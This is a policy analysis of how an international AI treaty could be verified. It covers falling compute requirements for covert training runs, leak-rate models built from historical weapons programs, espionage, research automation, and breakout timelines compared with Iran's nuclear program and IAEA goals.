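Even at the slowest rate, the project shrinks from 10,000 chips to 1,000 in about two years. The treaty's designers trust satellites and power monitoring to detect a project of 10,000 chips, but mostly not one of 1,000. In the last column, the project fits within the treaty's allowance for undeclared chips, so a state could repeat the run without hiding any chips.

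The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows for some efficiency gains. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives monitors a hundredfold margin. If a capability needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty takes effect, it would fall below the monitored range after 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, or after 1.7 years if efficiency rises 16-fold each year.

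These dates are based on four assumptions: the rate stays constant, it is the same for large and small training runs, the covert project learns of every improvement, and the level of capability that counts as dangerous does not change.

### A fixed threshold or a moving frontier

That last assumption suits a government that fears one particular capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. For a government that fears losing its lead, what counts is the gap between the covert project and its rivals. If a new method triples what everyone can do with their chips, a project with a hundredth of its rivals' computation still has a hundredth. But that disadvantage may be smaller than it sounds. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' equation, a hundredfold difference in training computation is worth

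0.168 × ln(100) ≈ 0.77

units of capability, and the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year. A covert project with equally good methods would therefore be about 1.4 years behind. The values of k from the three Llama generations give between 1.0 and 1.7 years.

It is generous to assume that a secret team's methods would be as good as its rivals'. The team would have to run its experiments on the same few chips that it uses for training, and distillation could not take it past its rivals, because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. An agreement can also remove the distinction between the two fears. If lawful developers have to stop at a ceiling, the frontier stays fixed, and a covert project that keeps improving its methods needs less and less time to reach it.

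### Running the finished model

A state that has trained a model also has to run it. Scher thinks running a dangerous model takes little computation compared with the harm it could do. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. For a task like that, one copy of the model on a few chips may be enough.

A state that wants AI to replace a research institute or direct thousands of military operations needs many copies of a model. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and performs two operations with each parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would produce 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies working at 50 tokens a second each. The 80 chips in the table could run 800 copies. A workforce of 100,000 copies would need 10,000 chips and about 14 megawatts, making the project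 large enough to leave physical traces again.

Running a model is getting cheaper too. Scher's post cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of better hardware and competition. The need to run many copies therefore keeps a project large for longer, but not indefinitely.

### Methods that work only at scale

Some efficiency improvements do little for a small project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares transformers with LSTMs, the older language model design they replaced. The researchers trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

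Their results, extended to 10²³ FLOP, imply a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold between the LSTM and a modern transformer. Most of it comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. On this account, much of the progress that analysts attributed to a stream of new ideas came from a few old ones whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. A project limited to a small cluster would not get the full benefit, and a treaty that capped the size of training runs would also slow the measured progress.

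If small runs benefit less, the times in the table are too short. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement falls threefold a year until it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP and only twofold a year after that. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 6.9 years instead of 5.7.

It is unclear how far to trust this. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out in its newsletter that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Companies now filter their training text, generate more of it with other models, and build practice tasks for the skills they want. A small project could also use good data if it could get it. Scale therefore slows the shrinking of covert projects by an unknown and perhaps small amount.

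### Restricting the research itself

An agreement could also ban research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for such a ban besides the steady trend. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate, and monitors might get little warning of the next jump. Second, someone might find an approach outside today's methods that needs far less computing power.

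Governments would also have to verify a ban of this kind. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how they could do so, without settling which research to ban. The main difficulty is that developing new ideas takes so little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. He calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable". The draft treaty would let anyone own twice as many as eight H100s without declaring them.

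Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the best models have to test their ideas in large experiments, which monitors are more likely to notice. Scher notes that nobody outside the companies has established how much a shortage of computing power slows this research.

He lists 28 measures. Eight are for finding or deterring covert projects, and these include whistleblower channels, search warrants under international authority, and sting operations against chip owners who might rent to a secret project. Twelve apply to known AI organizations, five apply to registered chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find covert projects, and automated code review is the best way to watch known organizations.

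One of the measures for registered chips relies on the violator's need for scale. A secret team might develop a method on a few hidden chips and then want to use a monitored data center for the big training run. If inspectors review the code for every large run, they can ask where an unfamiliar method came from. These reviews protect the largest data centers, but they can't help if the team also trains in secret.

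Scher expects a criminal ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would lengthen the 5.7 years in the table to 57. But a ban deters companies and universities far more than it deters a government that has decided to cheat, which could assign its own researchers to the work. A small effort may also make more than proportional progress if it concentrates on the best ideas.

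The ban would be harder to verify if AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but it might later need only chips, to run both its experiments and the AI systems doing the research. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for this reason, and he remains uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions. Research is considerably harder to watch than large-scale training, and the long-term value of limits on training depends on watching it.

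### Detectable now, less so later

Because the requirement is falling, the answer may lie between the two cases set out earlier. Covert AI may be fairly easy to expose while frontier training fills large buildings, but harder to expose than a bomb program once it no longer does. Scott Alexander takes this view in *Introducing Plan A*. He argues that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, governments that don't trust each other can't have a workable agreement, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks stopping the trend entirely would take intrusive controls or slower economic growth, and he wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a couple of decades.

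Scher and colleagues share the worry but would halt the research. The *AI 2040* plan would instead publish it so that each side can see what the other knows. A covert project could read the results too, so the plan steers developers toward improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks and methods that help only on very large clusters.

Uranium enrichment went through a similar change when centrifuges replaced far larger plants, but a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material. No one has established a comparable minimum for AI. In an online discussion, *Additional research for Plan A*, one commenter puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly one H100 at its peak. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10²⁴ operations, the same as the draft treaty's limit. This estimate makes it hard to argue that training a comparable AI must require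 a facility large enough to see from orbit. It doesn't show that anyone could do it with so little compute, because the figure for the brain is very rough and a child starts with what evolution has already built in.

The 1.5 percent of chips that the plan's monitors might fail to trace would be enough for a secret frontier run even today, if someone gathered them in one place. Such a run is detectable because the chips need hundreds of megawatts, or tens of megawatts for a slower run on fewer chips. As efficiency rises, this power demand is the first evidence to disappear.

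If an agreement started sooner, there would be fewer unrecorded chips and, Scher and colleagues think, probably no large secret state data centers yet. Its limits could also fall as methods improved. But the draft treaty's limit for undeclared chips is already only 16 H100s, about two servers, and each further cut would bring it closer to ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

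## How many people a covert program needs and how secrets leak

A covert AI project might need few people as well as few chips. It would then have fewer potential informants like the defector who helped expose Iraq's nerve agent and the chemist who revealed Russia's. Building leading AI models already takes far fewer researchers than the first atomic bombs took workers. How much a small staff helps a state keep a secret depends on who knows what the work is for, what happens to them if they talk, and whether foreign governments can reach them.

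### Counting the workers

| Program | Total | Researchers | Operators | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, June 1944 | 125,310 contractor employees | a couple of thousand at Los Alamos, others elsewhere | about 40,500 | about 84,500 |
| Soviet atomic project | about 600,000 over its life, a loose estimate | no reliable count | tens of thousands | about 100,000 prisoners in 1950, plus soldiers |
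| Biopreparat, late 1980s | 32,000 to 40,000 | about 9,000 scientists and engineers | 23,000 to 31,000 other staff | not counted |
| DeepSeek, end of 2024 | about 200 people credited on one model | about 150 | not counted | not counted |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | over 3,000 employees | not published | mostly other companies' staff | over 6,000 at one Texas site, employed by others |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, is the usual benchmark for the size of a secret program. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a peak of 125,310 people, taken from a once-secret personnel report. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives nearly 129,000, including military personnel. The personnel report is part of the official *Manhattan District History*, which covers Los Alamos, the laboratory that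 designed the bombs, in a separate volume, so these counts are least reliable for the scientists who knew the most.

Many more people passed through the Manhattan Project than worked there at its peak. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The construction force at Hanford, the plutonium site, lost about 20 percent of its workers in an average month. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000 workers and its *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives well over 600,000, probably because they use different end dates. These totals matter more for secrecy than the peak does, because people who leave still know what they learned on the job.

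Wellerstein has also seen estimates of about 600,000 people for the Soviet atomic project. Outsiders had great trouble counting them. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* gives a figure of over 20,000 prisoners at the plutonium complex in the Urals in late 1947. An old CIA document quoted in the Moscow Times article *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* lists about 60,000 convicts there, plus 25,000 captive soldiers. With the soldiers included, the second count is about four times the first, though the two may refer to different years.

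Biopreparat was the civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons program. Most of the staffing figures come from its former deputy director, Ken Alibek. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his estimate that Biopreparat had 40,000 staff and that the whole biological program had about 70,000, including military laboratories and the agriculture ministry. On another occasion, Alibek said about 32,000 people worked under him. According to the Federation of American Scientists, only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

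DeepSeek's count comes from the credits of its V3 model, published in December 2024. The OpenAI figure comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who wrote after leaving in 2025 that the company had grown from about 1,000 people to over 3,000 in a year. The AI figures are much smaller partly because they leave out most of the work, including making the chips, generating the electricity and putting up the buildings. The bomb programs had to mine uranium and build their own factories, whereas an AI company buys what it needs. If a treaty stopped a covert project from buying chips openly, the state might have to add smugglers or chip engineers.

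The comparison with nuclear and chemical programs is fairest when it counts only researchers. A few hundred people can produce a leading model, about as many as a small weapons laboratory employs. Construction workers are less of a risk to secrecy than they were in the 1940s, because building a data center is ordinary commercial work and gives them no reason to suspect anything. But if an agreement required states to declare every data center, any electrician who noticed that a site was missing from the register could expose it.

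### What secrecy did in three programs

The Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret from most of its workers. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, only officials and top scientists knew it. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and was told only that it was secret. The secrecy was also effective against Germany. When captured German physicists heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945, several at first refused to believe it.

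The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, whose spies were among the few people who knew about the bomb. At least four worked at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, and Hall, who was 19, both volunteered for ideological reasons. Two spies separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that it was not an American trick, and Soviet engineers copied the design for their first test in 1949. Spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, after codebreakers had read old Soviet telegrams.

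Compartments, which give each worker only the information needed for one task, were therefore of limited use. They kept 100,000 builders and operators from revealing much, but designers had to understand the whole device. The project also needed skilled people too badly to be selective, and several agencies shared the job of catching spies.

The Soviet atomic project relied more on isolation and fear. It built its most sensitive plants in ten closed cities that appeared on no map. Bukharin describes how the security services controlled each group of workers:

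- They sent no prisoners with sentences of under five years to nuclear sites. Those who finished the work served out their terms in remote camps, and many then had to live in the far north or Central Asia.
- Soldiers who had built the plants signed 25-year secrecy agreements, and the security service had orders to keep them on as civilian workers.
- Residents could at first leave only on business or for emergencies. Later, those who spent their vacations inside the fence received a bonus of half a month's salary.
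- Uranium had code names such as lead and tar, which differed between sites. A former chief engineer at the plutonium plant recalled that only the director knew the production plans.

German and Austrian scientists who had worked for the Soviet project after the war were its weak point, because they would eventually go home. The Soviet authorities kept them away from weapons work and made them wait two years before leaving, but the scientists still gave Western intelligence much of its early information about sites, people and methods. Other insiders also provided information. One CIA report, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, came from a man who had worked at the building site of a secret plutonium plant in Siberia.

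These measures hid what happened inside the plants better than they hid where the plants were. By 1965 American intelligence had found every Soviet center for producing fissile material, largely from the air. It also had fairly accurate estimates of how much electricity the uranium enrichment plants used, but it didn't know how efficiently they used it, so its estimates of their output were poor. The Soviet Union had opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and was running a full industrial one by 1964, but that July American analysts judged it unlikely that the country was producing significant amounts of uranium-235 with centrifuges.

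Foreign governments could face the same problem with AI. Power lines and cooling equipment may show how much computing a site can do, but its training methods determine what it can achieve, and outsiders would probably need an informant at the site or a hacker in its network to learn about them. Secrecy also had a drawback for the Soviet Union, which declined to patent its centrifuge or to object when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it, patented a version in the West.

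Biopreparat was smaller but stayed secret for longer. The Soviet leadership ordered its creation in 1971 and signed the treaty banning biological weapons the next year. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a special clearance for the program that was more restrictive than the one for nuclear work and that very few officials held at first. The scientists he and a colleague interviewed had all attended security briefings that claimed the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but the claim gave people who knew about the treaty a reason to keep working.

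The West had suspicions about the program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed bad meat and nobody outside could prove otherwise. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the program was ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had broken the treaty.

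Pasechnik's information was limited because even Biopreparat's managers didn't know how the leadership had decided on the program. A defector from one compartment may prove that a program exists without revealing what the government means to do with it.

### A simple leak model

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same probability p of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks in one year is (1 − p)ᴺ. Over t years, the chance of at least one leak is

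1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure p in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He used three secrets that came out: the surveillance programs of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about 4 leaks per million people per year. The FBI case suggests a much higher rate. It involved about 500 people and came out after about six years. That is one leak in 3,000 person-years, or about 330 per million people per year (3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per person).

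| Annual leak rate per person | 500 people, 1 year | 500 people, 10 years | 50,000 people, 1 year | 50,000 people, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

A program of 50,000 people is much more likely to leak than one of 500 at either rate. But the uncertainty about the leak rate p matters nearly as much as the hundredfold difference in size. Depending on p, a team of 500 could be almost sure to keep its secret for a decade or likely to lose it.

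Grimes's estimates have errors in both directions. Secrets that never came out are missing from his sample, which makes p too high. But he counted about 30,000 people for the NSA, roughly its whole staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programs that leaked. That makes p too low for the people who did know. In a well-compartmentalized program, N should be the number of people who understand enough to reveal something important. If only 500 of 50,000 workers do, N should be 500.

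The chance that any one person leaks in a given year, p, can vary widely between programs. If about 2,000 people worked at wartime Los Alamos for two and a half years, the four known spies come to one per 1,250 person-years, or 8 × 10⁻⁴. The Soviet program Biopreparat had about 9,000 scientists and engineers and went about 15 years before its first major defection. That is one defector in 135,000 person-years, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a hundredth of the Los Alamos rate.

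Both figures are rough. Counting the soldiers stationed at Los Alamos might halve its rate, and Biopreparat's rate would be about twice as high if its staff grew gradually. Even with both adjustments, the Los Alamos rate would be more than twenty times the Biopreparat rate. For a covert AI team of 500 working for three years, the chance of a leak would be 70 percent at the unadjusted Los Alamos rate and about 1 percent at the unadjusted Biopreparat rate. The chance of a leak may therefore depend more on which government runs the project than on how many people it employs.

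The model also assumes that people leak independently and that a leak amounts to exposure. But people in a frightened or loyal group may all stay silent, and one defection may encourage others. A leak exposes a program only if it reaches someone who understands the information, believes it and is willing to use it. The Los Alamos spies told Moscow a great deal without exposing the Manhattan Project to anyone else. Also, p can change during a program, for instance if workers start to fear what they are building.

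### A small world of researchers

Foreign governments could watch for leading AI researchers who suddenly disappear from public life. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI. Many of them have published papers, spoken at conferences or worked with colleagues abroad. If 200 well-known researchers stopped publishing and left their jobs within a few months, other researchers would notice.

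A halt in publication can give away a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. His suspicion was correct, though he had no proof and had not located any of the work.

Looking for scientists who have stopped publishing or left their public jobs would work less well for AI. The leading companies already keep much of their research private, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have joined one of them. A state could also leave well-known researchers in their public jobs, have them advise the covert team part-time, and recruit graduates whom nobody abroad knows. DeepSeek built much of its team from young researchers trained in China. A covert project that copied known methods could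 probably manage without well-known researchers, but one that had to invent its own methods would need rarer skills.

Isolation would be harder to impose in some countries than in others. In an AI Frontiers article on an American "Manhattan Project for AI", the policy researcher Dean Ball predicts that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nearly half of top-tier AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, which would complicate American background checks. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, replies that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups with direct access to the most advanced model. The Chinese government has more power than the American government to restrict people's movement, but researchers who resent the restrictions may work badly or try to leave.

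### Whistleblowers and human spies

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a RAND researcher who once recruited agents for the CIA, describes AI workers as unusual targets for recruitment. The traditional motives for spying are money, ideology, compromising information and ego. Mulligan adds that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI because of the dangers it may pose. Some would care little about which country wins a technological race but might help a government that promised to develop AI carefully. Worry about AI's dangers could also prompt a researcher to report a violation without being recruited.

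He also expects AI to make it harder to meet a source safely. Security services have long had more camera footage than anyone could watch. Software that recognizes faces and patterns of movement can now search it for a foreign officer who passed the same stranger twice. Language models also help people make up convincing secrets to sell to spies. A tip about a hidden data center would need more checking than before, and Al-Shifa gives governments a reason to insist on it.

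To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests secure reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in their cases, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offense even when a superior orders it.

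Such protection works best when the government wants to know about the violation. A 2025 California law, for example, bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't protect someone who reveals a secret government project. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's Dimona nuclear center, where he had been a technician. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. His case shows that one technician can reveal a great deal, and that a foreign promise of asylum may not be enough to keep a whistleblower safe.

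Interviews are another way to reach insiders. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose inspectors used it on 5,000 researchers, of whom 10 worked on a covert project, and it misclassified 2 percent of each group. It would probably flag all 10, along with about 100 innocent people. The results could help inspectors decide whom to question again, but a government could plausibly dismiss any single accusation.

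### Hackers

AI research takes place on computers, so a foreign government may not need an informant to expose a covert program. A hacker who got into the right network could copy code, training records and messages. Bukharin notes that Soviet nuclear managers sent their most sensitive documents by hand and prepared some plans in single copies. An AI team could protect a few plans this way, but not its code, which has to be on a computer to run.

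A covert project can disconnect its network from the outside world. AI Frontiers describes guarded buildings with no outside connections, phones or USB drives. An attacker would then have to tamper with the hardware before delivery, pick up the equipment's electromagnetic emissions from nearby, or recruit someone who works there. A major intelligence agency could do any of these, and RAND's study assumes that the most capable agencies can assign more than 1,000 people to hacking operations. But all three methods require the agency to know or suspect where the project is. Cyber-espionage should therefore be better at revealing what a known company is doing than at finding an unknown site.

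The suppliers and officials around a covert project may be easier targets than the project itself. An investigator might be able to identify the site from an invoice for several thousand chips, a payroll or a construction schedule, without stealing the secret model. Such records are often kept on ordinary office computers.

Hacking can also help the covert project. Because a trained model is a set of files, a state that stole a leading one could do without the training run and much of the research team. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after its spies obtained a bomb design, but a state that stole a model would need only enough chips to run it.

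### Automating the research team

AI systems have begun to do some of the work of the people who might reveal a secret project. The best figures come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in showing rapid progress. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent figure.

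The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

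*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues, had AI agents work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Writing code and running experiments therefore seem closer to automation than deciding which results to believe.

None of these figures shows that a frontier company can manage with a smaller staff. A company whose engineers get twice as much done may start twice as many projects, since it is competing for customers as well as trying to build better models. A covert project has a stronger reason to use automation to stay small. If AI let 50 people do the work of 500, the chance of a leak over three years would fall from 70 to 11 percent at the Los Alamos leak rate. The reduction might be smaller, because a team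 of 50 would be harder to divide into compartments and each member would probably know most of the secret.

Scher thinks automation could help or hinder inspectors. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, particularly if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But constantly monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people. Inspectors at a declared company could therefore record everything its automated researchers do, but they would have to find a hidden site before they could do the same there.

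Replacing people with AI also means the program needs more chips and electricity. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 copies of a large model would need about 10,000 H100s and 14 megawatts. This trade would help a state that can hide its electricity use more easily than it can trust its scientists, but not one with loyal scientists and few chips.

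## Whether detection comes in time: training runs and nuclear breakout

Evidence such as an informant's report, a missing chip or an unusual building is useful only if other governments get it while they can still act. Nuclear inspectors schedule their visits using estimates of how long that period lasts. AI has no agreed equivalent, and estimates of how long a covert project would need range from months to more than a decade.

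### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time depends mainly on how fast a state's centrifuges can enrich uranium and how enriched its uranium already is. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited both. It let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of an early type, each of which does at most about one separative work unit a year. Making a bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, so Iran would have needed about a year. American officials gave the same estimate, up from two or three months before the deal.

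The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then installed better centrifuges and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Most of the work lies in the early stages of enrichment, so going from 60 percent to weapon grade takes only about 60 units per bomb. Even the centrifuges that the deal allowed could have done that in

60 / 5,000 × 365 ≈ 4 days.

In July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than one week. When Israel attacked that June, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contained about ten significant quantities of uranium-235.

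Israeli and American strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. Any estimate made since then depends on assumptions about how much of that uranium Iran can still use and whether it has working centrifuges. If Iran has both usable uranium and working centrifuges, a hidden plant with a tenth of the capacity allowed in 2015 could enrich enough for one bomb in about six weeks. If it lacks either, breakout would take much longer.

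Breakout produces only the material for a weapon. Engineers still have to turn the uranium into metal, shape it, surround it with explosives and fit the device to a missile or aircraft. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran would need several months after breakout to make a weapon. Analysts still concentrate on breakout because enrichment takes place in plants that inspectors may know about, whereas weapon builders can work in small, ordinary workshops. Once the material has left a known plant, outsiders may not find it again.

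### The IAEA's timeliness goals

For material that a state has declared, the IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's standard timeliness goals say how quickly inspectors should notice that a significant quantity has gone missing:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
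| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

As the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains, detection time should roughly match conversion time, so that inspectors notice a theft before the state can turn the material into finished bomb parts. Estimates of conversion time assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has practiced with dummy components, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The agency may accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

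The goal for metal doesn't fit this reasoning, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the month was up. Outsiders also can't easily check how often inspectors meet the goals. FDD (2017) found that the agency's yearly safeguards report for 2015 left out this information, which earlier reports had included.

The goals also set no deadline for finding a secret plant. Inspectors repeatedly missed such plants under the older safeguards, but Baker notes that every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Nuclear programs have often been slow enough that late detection still sufficed.

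### How long each stage of an AI program takes

An AI program has to gather chips, house and power them, train a model, and then use the model to gain some advantage. The time for each stage varies widely:

| Stage | Typical time | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips | one to several years | purchases, gaps in chip accounts |
| Building a very large data center | just over 1 year to 3.6 years | construction, power lines, cooling equipment |
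| Converting an existing site | about 4 months to 2 years | added power and cooling |
| Training a model | weeks to several months | electricity use and heat |
| Turning the model into an advantage | hours to many years | depends on the use |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought several hundred thousand chips into China, which took them about three years. The AI Futures Project assumes that a competent government could divert a useful stock of chips in the year before an agreement.

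The construction times come from Epoch AI's satellite survey, as reported by the property news site GlobeSt, and cover sites planned for about a gigawatt. Converting an existing site can be faster. Meta began its Prometheus site as a conventional data center in 2017 and turned it toward advanced AI in early 2025. Its expected power use rose from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days. A covert builder would probably be slower because it would have to hide its suppliers and contractors.

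A training run takes less time than most construction projects. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or about 57 days. Companies seldom train a model for much longer than a few months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. A slower run would draw less power but give investigators more time to detect it.

The length of the last stage is the hardest to estimate. If a model can find software flaws, a state could use it on the day training finishes, but a state that wants AI to transform its weapons research would have to wait for the research to be done. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how long it would take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Their median estimates are between 9 and 18 months, but they leave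 a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 3.6 years in one forecast and more than 15.5 years in another.

A covert AI program, like a nuclear one, becomes less visible as it advances. But a known enrichment plant gives inspectors a reason to count uranium, whereas a finished data center may look entirely lawful until the forbidden training run begins.

### Where the clock should start

If AI inspectors planned for a well-prepared violator, as nuclear inspectors do, they would assume that the chips were already installed and the training code already tested. They would then have perhaps two or three months from the start of the training run to detect it. The MIRI draft treaty's 90-day updates to its chip register could reveal missing chips, but a 29-day run on registered chips could start and finish between two updates. To catch such a run, inspectors would have to monitor declared data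 centers almost continuously.

An agreement can give inspectors more time by banning the stages that come before training. Suppose a state takes 15 months to build a secret site and three months to train a model there, and inspectors find the site ten months after work on it begins. If the agreement bans undeclared AI data centers, they have found a violation eight months before the model is ready, whereas a ban on the training run alone would not be broken for another five months. The broader ban doesn't provide this extra time if the state finished its secret site before the agreement took effect.

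A state could also break out openly by expelling inspectors and using its declared data centers for forbidden work, much as Iran could have enriched uranium further at plants the IAEA knew about. Analysts sometimes call the secret alternative "sneakout". Others would detect open breakout almost immediately, so the outcome would depend on how fast they could respond and how much computing power the violator had.

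That amount may grow during an agreement. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that if countries resumed racing, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. He wants data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. The forecaster Tom Davidson calls the extra compute "dry tinder", and the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda repeats his criticism. The agenda suggests studying a version of the plan that limits compute.

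### A model of the shrinking window

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* how much time a country that has paused its AI development would have to respond to a rival's secret advance. Gan imagines two countries that stop improving their AI while one is six months ahead. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by copying what the leader knows. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap shrinks.

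In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a units of capability a month, copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G. The follower catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

The ratio δG/a compares copying with the follower's own research at the start. When it is about 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In the full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and copying provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The leader keeps its lead if

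detection delay + response delay < catch-up time.

It also keeps its lead if the pause is due to end before the follower catches up, because the leader then restarts anyway.

The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later faces the same gap in capability but closes it faster:

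| Months of compliance before cheating | Catch-up time in months | Does a ten-month alarm and response suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | no |
| 18 | 7.10 | no |
| 24 | 5.74 | no |

By interpolation between these values, a total delay of ten months becomes too long after about seven months of compliance. The response can take up much of the delay. Israel bombed Syria's reactor roughly half a year after obtaining the photographs that identified it. After two years of compliance in Gan's model, a six-month response would be too slow even if detection were instant.

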